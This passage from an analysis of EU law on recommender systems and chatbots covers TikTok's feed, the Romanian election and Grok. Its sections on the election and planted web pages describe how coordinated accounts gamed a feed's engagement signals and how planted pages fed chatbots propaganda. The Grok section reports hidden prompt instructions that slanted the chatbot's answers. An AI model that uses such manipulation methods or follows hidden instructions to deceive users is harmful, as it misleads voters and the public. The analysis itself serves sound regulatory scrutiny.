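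Short-sighted systems, which optimise only for the next video, can shift tastes too. If she had started out finishing 65 percent of dieting videos, such a system would also have picked them, and she would still have ended up finishing 90 percent. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, both kinds of system pushed users' preferences towards one spot, though the short-sighted kind did so less strongly. The researchers scored each system by how far it moved preferences from the course they would have taken under random recommendations. The planning system scored 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 percent worse than a system with a built-in penalty for shifting preferences.

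Engineers may also build a planning system by accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines a common set-up in which the system picks one item at a time based on a predicted long-term measure, such as the hours a user will spend in the app over the next month. Under mild assumptions, repeatedly retraining such a system on fresh data leads it to behave the same way as one that plans. Real feeds also filter and reshuffle items for variety, which may weaken the effect, but according to the paper, no one has yet studied by how much.

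The evidence so far comes from theory and simulation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much manipulative preference shift happens in practice. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives two reasons why this is hard to measure. Platforms keep their systems secret, partly to stop people gaming them, and calling a shift harmful involves a value judgement. For example, a feed that leads someone to take up cooking has also changed her preferences. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that it is difficult to tell whether a system is learning a preference or creating it, since both produce the same record of clicks.

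### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments provide firmer evidence, although most measure political attitudes or time spent rather than taste or health. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the one closest to TikTok, run on a short-video platform in China with more than 400 million daily users, who spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. In spring 2022 the platform ran a week-long campaign against late-night use, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It randomly assigned 10 percent of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it slightly raised the ranking score of these videos for each user in the group until one had appeared in their feed.

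The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. To explain the increase, Luo and colleagues argue that the feed had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that the reminders revealed this demand to the system, which then recommended more celebrity content.

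The experiment did not measure sleep or health, and some of those users may have got a feed they liked better. But the result is a problem for any regulator who asks for protective messages, because the recommender also learns from how users respond to messages in the feed. A platform that counted only how many people saw the reminders would have judged the campaign a success.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. Of the 9,386 adults in the sample, 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other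 narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

The researchers found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so making a platform's feed less divisive did not always reduce the time people spent there.

Researchers find larger emotional effects when they survey people while they scroll. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked the X feeds of American users for a week, after three days without changes. Some of the 1,256 participants saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, some saw more, and the rest were controls. Afterwards, those who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer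 towards the opposing party, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 among those who saw fewer such posts, and both rose by similar amounts among those who saw more. By the end of the experiment, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions.

Other experiments found weaker effects. Stray and colleagues review studies conducted with Meta in which showing users a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources had no effect on polarisation. They also describe a 2026 study in *Nature* by Gauthier and colleagues, who switched X users between the algorithmic and the chronological feed. Switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and did not change hostility between the parties.

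This evidence is of little help to someone trying to prove that a feed causes significant harm. The average effects are small, and the US experiments involved adults and mostly concerned politics. Stray and colleagues could only alter feeds on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. None of these experiments tested regulators' main worry about TikTok, that someone who is already unwell will be shown hundreds of similar videos in a row. An average over nine thousand people could easily hide severe harm to a few dozen, but it cannot show that such harm exists.

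### Article 5 applied to the feed

A company with a feed like TikTok's would struggle to deny that the feed is an AI system. It would contest nearly everything else in Article 5(1)(a), starting with whether the feed uses a prohibited technique. It would point out that infinite scroll and autoplay work without AI, and that recommender systems are designed to pick videos people will probably finish. It would also cite the Commission's guidelines, which treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users can control their preferences.

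An authority could answer with the Commission's description of TikTok in its DSA case. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) says that constantly "rewarding" users with new content fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", and that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. This is close to the techniques in recital 29 that people notice but cannot resist. If TikTok's controls do not work, as the Commission also alleges, the company loses much of its argument about lawful persuasion. The authority has a reasonable but untested case on this element.

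The specific decision is harder to establish, because the fifteen-year-old decided to open the app, but each video after that started by itself. The authority would have to treat staying on the app as the decision, or rely on the Commission's looser reading, which covers behaviour in general. It would then have to show that an average user of her age would have stopped sooner with a different feed. The platform can test this by switching off autoplay for some users and comparing the results, but an outsider usually cannot.

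Preference shift makes the comparison even harder. By the fifth dieting video in the example, she does want to watch them, so the feed seems to match her choice. The authority could see the impairment only by comparing her with how she would have been without the feed, which nobody can observe.

The case is weakest on significant harm. An authority would need to show harm more serious than lost sleep, such as an eating disorder or self-harm, and that the feed caused it or was reasonably likely to cause it. In individual cases, other causes are nearly always present. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts the case of Chase Nasca, an American sixteen-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg later reported on an internal TikTok review of his account. He had been in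 a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom the company withheld design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users might show whether the design harms people on average, but TikTok holds the data.

A company's risk assessment under the DSA could help to show that harm was likely. TikTok's 2025 assessment has a single category for what it calls online engagement risks, including extended use, repeated exposure to similar content, and social comparison. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, reports that TikTok rated these risks as "likely", with medium-high severity, and rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. An authority could use the rating as evidence that TikTok foresaw the harm. TikTok could reply that a medium risk across such a broad category is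 weak evidence that its feed is reasonably likely to harm anyone significantly.

The fifteen-year-old would have a stronger case under Article 5(1)(b), which doesn't require proof of a manipulative or deceptive technique or of an impaired decision. The Commission's example of a children's game with unpredictable rewards seems much like a video feed. TikTok would argue that it uses the same design for adults and does not exploit anyone's age, but the provision also covers unintended effects. The hardest requirement to meet would still be significant harm.

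### The high-risk listing that lawmakers dropped

Parliament had wanted to regulate recommender systems without banning them. In June 2023 it voted to add a new item to Annex III covering those that very large social media platforms use to recommend content posted by users. TikTok's feed would have qualified, since the Commission had designated TikTok as a VLOP that April.

Engagement ranking would have remained legal, but TikTok would have had to manage the feed's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The advantage for the fifteen-year-old would have been that these duties apply without proof that the feed has manipulated or harmed anyone.

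The listing did not survive the final negotiations with the Council. MLex's *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* confirms that negotiators rejected the amendment. The Act instead contains recital 118, which deals with AI systems and models inside services that the DSA already regulates. Its reasoning has three steps:

- AI that forms part of a VLOP or VLOSE is subject to the DSA's risk-management framework.
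- The "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act should therefore "be presumed to be fulfilled".
- The presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and someone identifies them in the models.

The presumption covers only obligations that correspond to the DSA's risk management. The ban in Article 5 is not such an obligation, so TikTok could not use the presumption to escape it. The presumption also has little effect on an ordinary feed, because without the high-risk listing, the AI Act imposes no risk-management duties on the feed that TikTok could be presumed to have fulfilled. It matters more for a general-purpose model inside a very large service, or for a feed that counts as high-risk for some other reason.

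The recital bases the presumption on the service being subject to the DSA's framework, but does not address what happens if the company neglects its duties under that framework. A sensible reading would withdraw the presumption from a company whose risk assessment was inadequate, but the text does not require this.

The other reason might be self-employment. MLex reports that recommender systems could come back within the Act's scope through its provisions on self-employment. One category in Annex III is headed "Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment". This arguably covers feeds, because many people earn their living by posting videos or selling goods on platforms, and the feed determines how many customers they reach. A change in the ranking can close a small business, leaving its owner without a livelihood, as dismissal can leave an employee.

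The text under the heading gives the argument less support. It covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by targeting job advertisements. It also covers systems intended for making decisions about the terms, promotion or termination of work-related relationships, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring their performance. Most people who post videos have no such relationship with the platform, and the feed is intended to entertain viewers. The argument is more plausible where a platform pays creators under a contract according to how their videos perform. It is strongest for a system that places targeted job advertisements, because Annex III mentions them.

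Even if the argument succeeded, the duties would apply only from December 2027 and would mainly benefit creators. Viewers might benefit indirectly, since a provider of a high-risk system has to consider risks to health and fundamental rights generally. TikTok could then invoke recital 118 to claim that its work under the DSA already satisfied the corresponding duties.

### What the DSA requires of a feed

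Since lawmakers left feeds mostly to the DSA, the girl's protection depends largely on five of its articles.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Do not design or operate interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions |
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems and any options for changing them |
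| 34 | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |

Articles 25 and 27 exempt small companies, unless they run a VLOP.

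Article 25 of the DSA prohibits dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. It appears to fit the fifteen-year-old's case much better than Article 5 of the AI Act, because it does not require significant harm. But its second paragraph excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Nearly everything a platform does to keep consumers watching is a commercial practice, and nearly all personalised ranking uses personal data. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision about a transaction.

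The scope of the exclusion depends on what "covered" means. If it means every practice within the scope of those two laws, little of Article 25 is left, but if it means only the practices they prohibit, Article 25 can still fill gaps between them. Either way, excluded practices can still be illegal under those laws, but complaints about them go to consumer and data protection authorities, which apply their own tests and usually act country by country.

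Article 27 of the DSA responds to a common complaint that platforms explain too little about their recommendations. In *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, Ruohonen (2023) analysed the 2,863 valid responses to the Commission's public consultation on the DSA. In 583 answers, respondents said that platforms gave too little information about their recommendations, while in 58 they said the information was at least partly sufficient. People who answer such consultations are not a random sample. Platforms must now state in their terms which criteria matter most in a recommendation and why. If they offer several ways of ranking, they must let users switch between them directly from the feed. Users who read that watch time is the most important criterion will understand the feed better, but Article 27 does not require TikTok to give watch time less weight.

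Article 38 gives her an alternative to the personalised feed, though the platform need not make it the default. Article 38 would also allow the alternative to be quite absorbing, such as an endless, autoplaying feed of videos ranked by popularity in her country. If dieting videos were popular that month, she would still see plenty of them.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply directly to TikTok's ranking. Article 34(2)(a) requires the company to consider how the design of its recommender systems influences systemic risks, including those to users' well-being, and Article 35 lists adapting those systems as a possible remedy. The Commission can find a breach if the company assessed the risk carelessly or if its safeguards do not work. It does not have to identify a manipulative technique, a particular decision or an injured user.

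### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission has used Articles 34 and 35 in this way against TikTok. It opened its investigation in February 2024, according to Scottish Legal News' *EU investigation concludes TikTok is too addictive*, and announced preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. Addictive design means features that lead to compulsive or excessive use. The Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system.

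The European Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults. It says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls required time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender system.

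A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of interrupting people on four short-video platforms in a seven-day field study with 104 participants. One was a pop-up, and the other two gradually made scrolling more unpleasant through visual or haptic friction. Among very impulsive participants, the pop-up was the most effective. So a simple interruption can help some of the people who need it most, although a week is too short to show whether they would learn to ignore it.

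The Commission has since issued two more sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. The first, reported in ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026), came in July and concerned the privacy of minors, whose accounts adults could view. The second, on 6 November, concerned the recommender system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows users more and more content about sadness, isolation or body image after they show interest in it.

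Officials told reporters this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. As Martin reports, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules, since the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are supposed to vary the feed, do not work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers cannot yet check the results.

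Isola identifies a related weakness in TikTok's evidence. In its risk report, TikTok does not state how much repetition its dispersion techniques allow. It justifies its rating of the remaining risk partly by the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

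The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time, and make the controls easier to find, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). In a feed's scoring formula, that would mean reducing the weight on finishing a video and adding a large weight for stated preferences. This is a much bigger change than adding a reminder or a button. It would not rule out preference shift, because someone whose tastes have changed may sincerely ask for more dieting videos. But it would stop the system from treating every pause on a disturbing video as a request for another.

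TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control. All three sets of findings remain preliminary as of early December 2026. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of annual worldwide revenue.

### Is the DSA the right instrument?

The legal scholar Mark Leiser doubted that the DSA could deal with this kind of manipulation. *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (Leiser, 2024) uses a classification he developed with Cristiana Santos. Anyone can inspect visible dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes. "Darker" patterns become apparent only after they have worked. The "darkest" patterns are built into the system's architecture and often use algorithms that adapt to each user. For instance, an app might respond more slowly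 when a user is about to make a choice the company dislikes.

Leiser argues that Article 25 reaches only the interface. He compares the article to a building code that covers the colour of the walls and the fabric of the curtains but not the foundations. He suggests that the AI Act could regulate the systems beneath the interface.

His reading of Article 25 is plausible but open to challenge. The DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps, and Article 25 applies to how a platform organises and operates it as well as how it looks. A court could therefore decide that Article 25 covers the ranking. Even then, the exclusion for consumer and data protection law would remain, and it is probably the more serious limit on Article 25.

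For TikTok, the dispute matters less than it did when Leiser wrote. The Commission based its case on Articles 34 and 35, and the November findings concern the kind of hidden architecture he had in mind. His preferred alternative, Article 5 of the AI Act, also looks weaker now. He worked from a leaked draft, and under the final text an authority would have to prove the technique, the distorted decision and the significant harm, which is difficult for a feed. The DSA also allows a more suitable remedy, because the Commission can ask TikTok to change the weights and leave the videos alone, whereas a ban would remove the system from the market.

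The DSA has serious weaknesses. The company makes the first assessment of its own risks, and the law does not specify how much repetition or night-time use is too much. Nearly three years after the investigation opened, TikTok has not received a final decision. Drawing on Amnesty International's research into TikTok and depressive content, Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the case could lead to safer design but that real reform needs binding rules. The Commission seems to agree at least partly, since it has proposed specific limits on engagement-based recommendations to children and on addictive features.

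The gap Leiser describes is widest for smaller platforms. Articles 34, 35 and 38 of the DSA would not apply to a video app with ten million EU users, even if it copied TikTok's feed exactly. A national regulator could still enforce Article 27, and Article 25 where the exclusion does not apply. Outside the DSA, the fifteen-year-old would have to rely on consumer and data protection law, or on a case under Article 5 of the AI Act in which the company holds most of the evidence.

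## Systems tampered with: the Romanian election and Grok

TikTok's feed can also cause harm when it is not working as TikTok intends. In November 2024, thousands of coordinated accounts promoted a little-known candidate to Romanian voters, and he won the first round of a presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court then annulled. Outsiders had tampered with the feed. In the case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, people inside the company that runs it changed its political answers.

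### How outsiders gamed TikTok

Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, declared no campaign budget and campaigned almost entirely online. Four weeks before the vote, polls put him below 1 percent. On 24 November he won nearly 23 percent, or more than two million votes. Almost 9 million of Romania's 19 million people use TikTok. These figures come from *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. The agency relied mostly on declassified Romanian intelligence notes, TikTok's own reports, and the work of journalists and researchers.

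According to Romanian intelligence, nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and had done little until 11 November. Each account connected from its own internet address, so TikTok could not link the accounts by address. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave volunteers ready-made videos and told them to edit each one so that TikTok would treat it as original. They also sent volunteers to comment under other candidates' popular posts, using particular hashtags and emojis.

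Comments are useful for this because a feed learns from them. If ten of 1,000 ordinary users comment on a clip, its comment rate is 1 percent. If 100 coordinated accounts then watch it and all comment, the rate rises to 10 percent (110 out of 1,100). In a feed that gives comments a weight of 5, this raises the clip's score by 0.45, a large increase when certainty that a user will finish the clip is worth 1. Real platforms try to discount suspicious accounts, and the organisers' instructions were largely about how to avoid looking suspicious.

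The campaign also used more than a hundred influencers with over 8 million followers between them. They received money for videos that urged people to vote and described an ideal candidate without naming one. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. VIGINUM believes the influencers did not realise what they were part of, and it found no trace of the two organisations that had hired them. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate, had paid for the influencer campaign.

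The coordination is well established. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that "coordinated volunteers" had been at work, and it later reported a network of 27,199 fake accounts that had mostly posted comments. That network mainly promoted a nationalist party, AUR, and Georgescu only "to a lesser extent", so it does not confirm the intelligence services' figure of 25,000. In late November, TikTok had dismantled a much smaller pro-Georgescu network, which had 78 accounts and 1,781 followers according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

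It is much less clear who was behind the campaign and how many votes it won. The Romanian authorities suggested that a foreign state was involved, but VIGINUM notes that they did not identify one. It adds that heavy online exposure alone cannot explain why people voted for a candidate. Prosecutors charged an alleged funder, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of voter bribery, according to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet. They also charged Georgescu with six offences, none connected with the TikTok campaign.

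*TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness in which TikTok's "For You" feed showed far more content favouring Georgescu than content favouring his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert adds that nobody knows how much of the difference came from malign actors and how much from ordinary users, whose interest in a rising candidate would also push him up the ranking.

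The court annulled the first round on 6 December under Romanian electoral law. Romanians voted again in May 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before that vote.

### The Commission's case on the election

The Commission asked TikTok for information five days after the vote, ordered it to preserve documents on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), it said it suspected TikTok of failing to assess and mitigate risks to election integrity. One part of the case concerns "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of the recommender system, and another concerns TikTok's policies on political advertising. The suspected breaches are of Articles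 34 and 35 of the DSA, according to thediplomat.ro's version of the announcement, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024).

The Commission is investigating how well TikTok prepared for other people's attempts to manipulate its feed, including whether it took account of the country and its language. It does not accuse the company of wanting Georgescu to win. TikTok could therefore be both the victim of the campaign and in breach of the DSA. The Commission's March 2024 guidelines recommended that very large services consider setting up a dedicated team before each election, with staff who know the local context and language.

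Two years later, the Commission has not issued even preliminary findings on the election. TikTok's binding commitments of December 2025 left the election inquiry open, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that officials were still requesting a large amount of evidence from TikTok and could also learn from other European elections, DailyBusiness.ro reported in *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

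Nobody has settled what counts as adequate preparation, which is part of the difficulty. KPMG, which audits TikTok's compliance, declined to give an opinion on the platform's handling of these risks in 2024. Albert reports that KPMG first wanted to see the criteria behind the Commission's open proceedings.

### Who would breach Article 5?

The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act took effect in February 2025, so they could not have applied to the 2024 campaign. If someone repeated the campaign today, probably nobody would breach them.

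Article 5 prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys one of the banned techniques. The organisers did not supply TikTok's recommender. They arguably used it, and Article 5 does not mention deployers, but the Act elsewhere describes a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, which the organisers did not have. The AI system itself must also deploy the banned technique, and here people did most of the deceiving. Article 5 would apply more easily to the organisers if they had run their own AI system, such as a language model that wrote the comments, but volunteers can copy comments from a Telegram channel without one.

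TikTok is plainly the provider of its feed. An authority could argue that the feed misled people by presenting a faked trend as a real one, and that the Commission's guidelines do not require anyone at TikTok to have intended this. TikTok would cite recital 29, which sets a limit for outside factors that a company may be unable to foresee, but it almost certainly foresaw covert influence campaigns. Its rules prohibit them, and it says it removed six networks aimed at Romanians in 2024 alone. But those removals help TikTok, because the guidelines excuse incidental manipulation if a company took appropriate precautions.

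Even if the precautions were poor, the authority would have to show that the feed was at least likely to change how people voted. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered a similar problem in a 2012 case about Russian television, excerpted in the textbook chapter *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*. The court accepted that coverage must have some effect on voters, but thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to link publicity to a number of votes. One party failed to enter parliament despite generally favourable coverage, while another did much better with poor coverage.

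It would still be unclear whether Article 5 covers the harm involved, because a voter misled into choosing Georgescu has not obviously suffered physical, psychological or financial harm. Recital 29 mentions those kinds of harm "in particular", so a court could accept others, and Article 5 also covers harm to groups. Agence Europe's *VIGINUM recommends creation of European centre of excellence* reports that the head of VIGINUM identified damage to voters' confidence in the electoral process as one of the campaign's main harms. Whether lost confidence counts as significant harm under Article 5 is untested.

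### AI intended to influence elections

Annex III, point 8(b), of the AI Act avoids most of these problems of proof, because nobody has to show that a voter changed their mind or suffered harm. It classifies as high-risk any AI system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or people's voting behaviour. It does not cover systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

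The difficulty is the word "intended", which refers to the use the provider describes. TikTok offers its feed as entertainment, so the feed would stay outside point 8(b) even if there were proof that it had decided the Romanian election. Point 8(b) has no test based on effects, unlike Article 5, which applies to a system's objective or effect.

*A Series on the EU AI Act, Pt. 3* (Lazaro Cabrera, 2024), written for the digital rights group CDT Europe, leaves open whether recommender systems that suggest election content could be high-risk. The Act's wording suggests that a general-purpose feed is not. The answer is less clear for a feature that a platform builds specifically to get people to vote, because turnout is arguably a form of voting behaviour.

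Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a third party who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It would be odd to read this rule as covering the Romanian organisers. They found a new purpose for TikTok's feed, but they did not control it and could not have documented its design or arranged human oversight.

Lazaro Cabrera thought that high-risk status would add little to the DSA, because the DSA already gives users more transparency and choice about recommendations. She is right about transparency and choice, but Article 15 of the AI Act would also require a high-risk system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its output, including by corrupting the data it learns from, which is close to what happened in Romania. TikTok could argue that its DSA duties already cover this, but smaller platforms have no such duties, so the requirement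 would be new for them.

Point 8(b) applies from December 2027. Read literally, it will cover a chatbot that a party openly offers as a campaign tool, but not one whose owner secretly tells it to favour that party.

### Grok: changes from the inside

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and took over X in March 2025. Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on X. Like most chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation and that users normally do not see. Several times in 2025, changes to these instructions altered what Grok told people about politics.

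In February, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

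In July, xAI itself instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. The company apologised and blamed an update that, for 16 hours, had caused Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

xAI thus described the first two episodes as the work of employees acting alone and the third as a mistake. Other changes look more deliberate. On 10 July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates. The New York Times tested successive versions of the prompt on 41 political questions and reported in September 2025 that by 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues,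 had moved to the left. A few sentences of instructions can evidently change a chatbot's politics overnight, though not always in the direction its owner wants.

The Commission has investigated X over sexualised images made with Grok. Around the start of 2026, X users had Grok undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to examine whether X had assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report beforehand. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being,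 but not political answers.

On the same day, the Commission extended an older investigation into X's recommender system to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The switch makes political slant in Grok more important, since one company would control both the chatbot's answers and the ranking of posts through the same technology. The Commission had already stepped up its scrutiny of the feed before Germany's February 2025 election, amid claims that Musk might use it to amplify posts from the far-right AfD, according to Democracy Reporting International.

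Neither investigation had led to a decision by early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to include it either way. If the Commission agrees, X would have to assess Grok's effects on civic discourse and elections, because the DSA lists these among the systemic risks. A DSA case could then cover political slant without anyone having to call it manipulation.

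### Is a hidden slant deceptive?

For Article 5 of the AI Act to apply, someone would have to classify the tampering as a manipulative or deceptive technique. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot state falsehoods fits the Commission's description of a deceptive technique. An instruction to ignore certain sources is harder to classify, because every sentence in the answer may be true even though the answer gives the misleading impression that the chatbot looked at the evidence and reported what it found.

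That impression can be enough, since accurate information can still mislead, and xAI advertises Grok as a seeker of truth. The Commission has applied similar reasoning to X under the DSA. Its enforcement record lists a €120 million fine in December 2025, partly for selling the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified identity. Selling a partisan chatbot as neutral misleads people about its reliability in much the same way.

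The main argument against banning undisclosed slant is that newspapers and broadcasters have slants too, often without announcing them, and a ban could give regulators power over political opinion. No chatbot is perfectly neutral either, because training data and human raters push its answers in some direction even if the owner does nothing. A workable test might be whether the company secretly instructed or trained the system to favour a side while telling users otherwise. By that test, the February instruction looks deceptive. The July instructions are a weaker case, partly because xAI had begun publishing its prompts. However, few users are likely to have read them, and a prompt does not reveal a slant that comes from training.

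Slanted recommendations are even harder to trace to an owner. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* cites findings that TikTok, X and Instagram all recommended right-leaning content to non-partisan users more than twice as often as left-leaning content before the German election. Three companies with different owners are unlikely to have secretly adjusted their systems in the same direction, so the cause may have been what users engaged with.

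An authority that established deception would still have to show that Grok's answers had distorted a decision, such as a vote, and that significant harm resulted. Controlled trials have found that chatbots can shift political opinions, which would help to show the distortion. The harm can fall on the user or on someone else, but it must follow from what the user was led to do. If Grok's false claims about a minority persuade a reader to attack someone, the victim's injuries count. The distress of a Jewish reader who sees Grok praise Hitler fits less easily, because it comes directly from the post rather than from anyone's decision. The same problem arose with the pictures in which Grok undressed children. Grok did not manipulate anyone into requesting them, so Article 5(1)(a) was of little use to the children, and lawmakers had to write the new bans that took effect on 2 December.

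### Planted web pages

Outsiders can slant a chatbot's answers too, by publishing web pages that it draws on. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested this in March 2025 with 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites spreading Russian propaganda. It put each claim to ten major chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33 percent repeated the false claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent gave no answer.

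Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. In their test of four chatbots, about 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites. The references mostly appeared on topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, which suggested to them that the cause was a shortage of reliable sources rather than successful grooming. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its prompts. Two thirds of those prompts either presumed the falsehood or asked for it, so the 33 percent is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. Both tests used chatbots that companies have since replaced.

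The people who plant the pages are in the same legal position as the Romanian organisers, since they neither supply nor run the chatbot. The company that supplies or runs it can no longer claim that the tactic was unforeseeable. Its warnings and safeguards are a weaker defence here, because the Commission's guidelines also expect it to keep the system out of sensitive settings such as elections. A company whose general chatbot answers questions about candidates has not done that.

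### Can the bans work against disinformation?

Lazaro Cabrera thinks the two bans will rarely matter because both set too high a bar. The techniques are hard to detect. Someone who does detect one must separate its effect from everything else that influences a person, show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, and establish a risk of significant harm. Much of the evidence would emerge only through extensive testing of the system.

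She wrote in May 2024, and the Commission's guidelines have since made the standard slightly easier to meet. They refer to the average member of the targeted group, so an authority does not have to find a voter whose mind changed. That would help in a case about Grok, but the requirement of significant harm remains, and the change helps very little with disinformation that humans write and a feed only distributes.

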